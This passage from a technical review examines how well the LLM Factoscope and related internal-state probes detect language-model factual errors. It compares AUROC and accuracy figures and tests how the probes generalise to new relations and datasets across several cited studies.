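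An AUROC of 0.952 and an accuracy of 96 percent are not directly comparable. In Aiersilan's results, one linear probe had an AUROC of 0.914 and an accuracy of 82.5 percent on the same data. If the scores for true and false answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.952 would correspond to an accuracy of about 88 percent on balanced data, and an accuracy of 96 percent to an AUROC of about 0.99. The Factoscope's accuracy of 96 percent is therefore better than it looks beside these newer results, but it was measured on different facts and language models.

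The larger obstacle is that in both studies the language model read a true or false answer from the dataset, and the probe then examined its internal states. The Factoscope instead judges a word that the model is about to produce itself. In a pilot with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues took the direction they had found with supplied answers and applied it to answers that the model generated, and the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477. A linear probe might still work well on generated answers if it were trained on such answers, but their main results do not cover this.

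For the same reason, Aiersilan's low scores for sampling methods (at most 0.541) are little evidence about SelfCheckGPT. Sampling measures how much the model's own answers vary, which isn't directly connected to whether a supplied answer is true. The Factoscope comparison uses the models' own answers, so SelfCheckGPT's weak results there need another explanation, perhaps that the models often repeat the same mistake.

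Suresh and colleagues come closer to the Factoscope's task because they tested detectors on answers that the models generated. Their method, CLAP, treats the vectors from all the layers as a sequence and learns which ones to weigh most heavily. Across five language models, when trained on each model's most probable answers, CLAP beat a linear probe on the last layer by 0.1 to 2.5 AUROC points out of 100. This margin may overstate the value of combining layers, since the last layer is often not the best one. The linear and non-linear probes differed by at most one point. On two sets of familiar questions, a linear classifier trained on compressed vectors from every layer, joined together, did as well as CLAP or slightly better.

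For Llama 3.1, an uncertainty measure based only on output probabilities scored 69.7, slightly above the 68.1 that CLAP scored with the same training. For the original Llama, CLAP led by nine points, so the value of internal states depends heavily on the model.

Some evidence also favors non-linear probes. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, looked for individual tokens that belong to invented names, dates and citations within longer texts. Their neural network had an AUROC of 0.953 on long factual answers, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. The gap was wider on trivia questions, 0.922 to 0.834, but the linear probe scored higher on medical questions, 0.965 to 0.955. Finding a few false tokens in a long passage may well require a more flexible detector than judging one short answer.

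Each probe's printed AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places on all four datasets. The two measures would hardly ever match that closely, so one column is probably a copying error. Removing the part of the training objective that gives more weight to difficult tokens lowered the neural network's AUROC by 0.372, several times its lead over the linear probe.

A more elaborate detector can also look better than it is if the comparison leaves out simple trained probes. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, treat the changes in a model's internal vectors from layer to layer as a signal over time and extract its strongest frequencies. Their detector scored between 80.7 and 94.7 percent AUROC on four datasets, compared with 57.0 to 80.2 for SelfCheckGPT. They cite the Factoscope but did not test it. They also did not test a linear probe trained on the same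 labelled answers, so part of the detector's lead over SelfCheckGPT may come from the labels.

Anyone with the Factoscope's recorded internal states could easily run the missing experiment by training a regularised linear probe on each layer, choosing the best layer without using the test data, and scoring it on the same answers. If the probe scored near 96 percent, the image networks and Siamese training would be unnecessary on familiar facts. A score near 88 percent would show that the larger design, or at least its use of many layers, picks up information that a single-layer linear probe does not.

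## Tests on new kinds of fact and what the signals track

The Factoscope is 96 to 98 percent accurate on the kinds of fact it was trained on. It may have learned how errors look in general, or only how they look for those kinds of fact. To find out, He and colleagues trained the detector on all but one kind of fact, or relation, and tested it on the one left out. They did this for book-author, celebrity-country and athlete-country because all six language models had enough data on them.

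| Language model | Book-author | Celebrity-country | Athlete-country | Factoscope mean | Activation classifier mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71.2% | 87.1% | 97.9% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 97.7% | 97.2% | 70.3% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 97.1% | 79.0% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 66.3% |
| StableLM-7B | 69.0% | 63.5% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama2-13B | 90.4% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 87.3% | 79.6% |
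| Vicuna-13B | 89.5% | 91.3% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 73.8% |

Over the 18 tests, the Factoscope's accuracy averaged 83.3 percent, SAPLMA's 75.0 and the single-layer activation classifier's 72.7. The Factoscope had the highest accuracy in 10 of them. These averages are calculated from the individual results because two of the averages printed in the paper, both for other detectors, are about three points too low.

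The Factoscope's mean accuracy over the six models is 97.5 percent on familiar relations. It drops by about 14 points on new relations, which raises the error rate almost sevenfold. The activation classifier drops by 12 points, so the Factoscope remains more accurate on new relations mainly because its accuracy on familiar ones was higher.

Results for individual models and kinds of fact also vary a lot around the averages. On book-author, the detector is nearly perfect for Llama2-7B and mediocre for GPT2-XL, while on athlete-country it is the other way round. Anyone applying the Factoscope to a new kind of fact would need labelled examples of that kind just to find out how well it works on their model.

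The held-out relations are also not entirely new to the detector. With athlete-country removed, the training data still contain celebrity-country and prompts about the home countries of Nobel laureates and historical figures. A famous athlete could appear in both the training and the test data. Leaving out every relation whose answer is a country would be a harder test. The first version of the paper does not specify whether the 100 support examples came from the held-out relation. If they did, the detector had labelled examples of the new kind of fact.

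StableLM's detector transfers worst. He and colleagues note that StableLM also ranks low on public leaderboards, and they suggest that the model learned the difference between factual and non-factual content less well than the others did. But its detector also had only 3,445 training cases, even before a relation was removed, while the other detectors had at least 21,254. On familiar relations, the same detector tied for the best score. That is hard to explain if StableLM's internal states barely distinguish true answers from false ones, but a flexible network fitted to a small, narrow dataset could easily do well on familiar relations and poorly on new ones. Training the Llama2-7B detector on 3,445 cases would help separate the two explanations.

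StableLM's result is also some evidence against the idea that its detector mainly recognises filler such as "the". Filler should look much the same after a prompt about a book as after one about an athlete, so a filler detector should transfer well to new kinds of fact.

### What each signal adds on new relations

For GPT2-XL, *LLM Factoscope* repeats the held-out tests while adding the signals one at a time.

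| Signals | Book-author | Celebrity-country | Athlete-country | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map | 66.5% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| + final-output rank | 65.9% | 87.3% | 92.9% | 82.0% |
| + top-k indices | 65.2% | 86.7% | 93.6% | 81.8% |
| + top-k probabilities | 71.2% | 87.1% | 97.9% | 85.4% |

The three logit-lens signals together add 4.6 points here, about twice their contribution on familiar relations. He and colleagues attribute this to the activation map depending heavily on the kind of fact, while the other signals depend on it less. This is plausible for the probabilities, which account for most of the gain and show how concentrated the probability is on one candidate without identifying it. It is less plausible for the indices, which identify the candidates and so differ between a prompt about an author and one about a country. Adding the indices made no real difference.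 Since scores for the same detector vary by a point or more between experiments, only the effect of the probabilities is large enough to take seriously, and it was measured on only one language model. Testing a detector without the activation map would check the explanation directly.

Reading every layer does not always help. On book-author, the activation classifier, which reads only one layer of GPT2-XL, reached 80.0 percent, well above the full Factoscope.

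He and colleagues recommend training the detector on data similar to what it will encounter in use. A history assistant, for example, should have a Factoscope trained on historical facts. This is sensible advice, but it narrows the tool's purpose, because the operator has to know in advance what users will ask about and needs labelled facts on those subjects.

### When the whole dataset changes

Moving from one relation to another is a small change, since the prompts are still short sentences with a name missing at the end. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger change in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and business descriptions in which people marked every claim not supported by the supplied source text. They then tested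 the detectors on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage.

For Llama2-7B, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD, and SAPLMA's fell from 0.749 to 0.552. ReDeEP, a method that compares how much a model draws on the supplied text and on its stored knowledge, scored 0.516 on SQuAD. All three SQuAD scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

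Even the scores on RAGTruth overstated how well the methods detect unsupported claims. About 86 percent of Llama2-7B's business descriptions contained an unsupported claim, compared with 52 percent of its answers and 46 percent of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else. Its AUROC was 0.712, while the published methods they compared it with, including SAPLMA and ReDeEP, scored between 0.704 and 0.746. Detectors can easily pick up this shortcut from internal states. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON format, and a linear probe on the last layer recognised those prompts perfectly.

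This shortcut would not work on the Factoscope's data, because every relation has equal numbers of factual and non-factual answers. The comparison is also loose because the tasks differ. A RAGTruth response is a passage, and an error is any claim the source does not support, even if the claim is true. The Factoscope checks a single word against a fact about the world, before the model has produced the word. Near-chance transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD therefore does not predict the same for the Factoscope, whose 83.3 percent average shows some transfer. The RAGTruth result does make it unlikely that the Factoscope would perform well on conversation or long answers without new training data.

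Combining many layers, as the Factoscope does, is probably not enough by itself to make a detector generalize. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) presents a detector that learns how much weight to give each layer. This detector beat other probes on average but did not generalize reliably across benchmarks.

### Errors that look like knowledge

A detector can also fail on familiar facts if its signals track something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. Their prompts, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", closely resemble the Factoscope's. The other prompts are about a person's mother, spouse or date of birth.

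Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. Given the prompt "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", the model's early layers gather stored information about Obama, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and the upper layers turn it into "Chicago", which is correct. (The paper's version of this sentence mistakenly says that Obama studied in Chicago.) With "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the same process can produce "Chicago", although the answer is Honolulu. When the prompt asks for the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, the model has almost nothing stored about her, so it outputs a generic city such as Portland. A detector that picks up the lack of recall can flag "Portland", but that signal is missing when the model gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace.

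To sort real errors this way, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning the answer depended on something the model had learned about the person. Otherwise they called it unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

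They then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Vectors of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
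| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row is a particularly strong reason to doubt that a high score shows a detector perceives truth. A person's page views separate correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as a probe does, without using any internal states. Among the least-viewed people, 94 percent of the model's answers were unassociated errors and 1 percent were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34 and 14 percent, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes about the people users are presumably more likely to ask about.

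The labelling procedure produces some of this contrast. It selects associated errors that depend strongly on the person's name, as correct recall typically does, so the two groups were bound to have similar attention patterns. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and show that disturbing the last token's vector or the name's vectors also affects both groups similarly. The selection may still favour confident errors, because blocking attention changes a sharply peaked distribution more visibly than a flat one. That would help explain why the answer's probability is useless for detecting these errors. The last-token probe's score of 0.69 is well above chance, so the internal states contain some information about associated errors.

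The Factoscope may have the same weakness. Its signals include the probabilities of the top candidates and the layer at which the final answer becomes the top candidate, both of which plausibly reflect recall. This is only a hypothesis, because *LLM Factoscope* does not separate the two kinds of error, and the scores on familiar relations put some limits on it. For Llama2-13B the detector mislabelled 1.7 percent of a balanced test set, so it missed at most 3.4 percent of the wrong answers. If 16 percent of the wrong answers were associated errors, as in LLaMA-3-8B, it must have caught at least nearly four fifths of them, far more than a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 would suggest. Signals from every layer may detect such errors better, associated errors may be rarer in the Factoscope's data, where filler counts as an error, or the detector may have been trained on the same facts in another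 phrasing. Applying the attention-blocking test to the Factoscope's prompts and scoring each kind of error separately would show which explanation is right.

The choice of relations matters too. Cheang and colleagues excluded country of citizenship because a model can often guess it from the form of a name, but two of the Factoscope's three held-out relations ask for a person's country. If a model assigns an athlete with a Norwegian-sounding name to Norway, and the athlete competes for the United States, the error depends on the name and may look much like recall. The results do not settle whether such guesses make errors harder to detect. Athlete-country has the lowest average of the three relations, 78.9 percent, but celebrity-country averages 85.3 percent, about the same as book-author.

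### Errors about facts the model knows

Earlier evidence is more encouraging for signals that follow a word through the layers. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked language models for the same fact in several wordings and kept the facts that a model got right in one wording and wrong in another, so ignorance cannot explain the errors. For instance, Llama2-7B-chat correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

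They then traced the probability of the model's output word at every layer, much as the Factoscope traces its rank. They used the logit lens and the tuned lens, a version with a trained correction for each layer. For correct answers, the probability typically rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. For wrong answers, the logit lens showed the word only in the last two layers, while the tuned lens often gave it a low probability from the early layers on. A linear classifier given both curves was right 87.9 percent of the time for Llama2-7B-chat, and between 82.2 and 87.8 percent for three other models.

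This design controls for fame better than the Factoscope's does, because it compares right and wrong answers about the same facts, but it does not control for wording. If one template often leads to evasive replies, the classifier can learn to recognise the template or the evasion. In a hand check of about 200 errors, only about half named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies. Jiang and colleagues also split the curves at random into training and test data, without holding out a relation, so the accuracy is for kinds of fact the classifier saw in training.

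Jiang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the weak detection of associated errors, but a model can store a fact without using it. When they switched off parts of the network at the subject's position, the wrong answers changed less than the correct ones. Many of the errors they studied may therefore be unassociated in Cheang and colleagues' sense, with the model failing to retrieve what it had stored. If so, a word's path across the layers reveals failed recall, whether or not the model had stored the fact, and is less informative when the model recalls the wrong thing.

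### More realistic true and false statements

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested whether SAPLMA's success depended on falsehoods that were too easy. The original data included statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", because Azaria and Mitchell had replaced the true ending with a random one. After closely reproducing the original results, Servedio and colleagues had the language model score possible false endings and chose among those it scored about as plausible as the true one. SAPLMA kept most of its accuracy on these statements, with a best average of 76.9 percent for Llama2-7B, compared with 82.8 percent in their reproduction on the original data.

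It mostly disappeared in their other test, which used answers that the models wrote themselves. They took questions from part of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, asked each model every question ten times, and kept the ones it answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the answers. SAPLMA's average accuracy was only 55 to 59 percent, depending on the layer, although it had trained on the same kind of answers from other quiz websites.

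The quiz test keeps only questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, so a detector can't use a subject's fame as a clue and has to judge the answer itself. The Factoscope has never been tested this way, since each of its relations mixes famous and obscure subjects. The quiz test is also unusually hard, because every question is a borderline case for the model and some of the automatic labels may be wrong. Its results therefore show how well a detector handles borderline cases, but provide little evidence of how it would do on an ordinary mix of questions.

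### Reading a second model

All the detectors above that read internal states take them from the model that wrote the answer, so they cannot be used on models available only through a commercial interface. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this limit by giving the source text, the question and the finished answer to a second, open model, which generates no text. A linear probe takes the average of the second model's middle-layer vectors over the answer and estimates whether the source supports everything in the answer.

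On RAGTruth, with answers from six models including GPT-4, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer. The same differences between tasks that Dubanowska and colleagues exposed slightly inflate these figures. Scoring each of the three tasks separately and averaging the results lowers the best score from 0.894 to 0.859. Asking the observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave 0.418 to 0.728, although this may understate their ability because only one untuned prompt was used. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one of the six models from the training data, AUROC on that model's answers fell by at most about 0.02.

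The linear probes transferred unevenly to another dataset, HaluEval, but their results were well above the near-chance results from SQuAD. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. Linear probes therefore do not always fail on new data, though the datasets differ too much to tell how much of the improvement is due to the new method.

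An observer could not simply replace the Factoscope, because the observer compares an answer with a text it is given, and "The film titled The Shining was directed by" comes with no text to check. The observer would have to rely on its own stored information about the director, and its internal states would not show whether the other model had recalled the name or guessed it.
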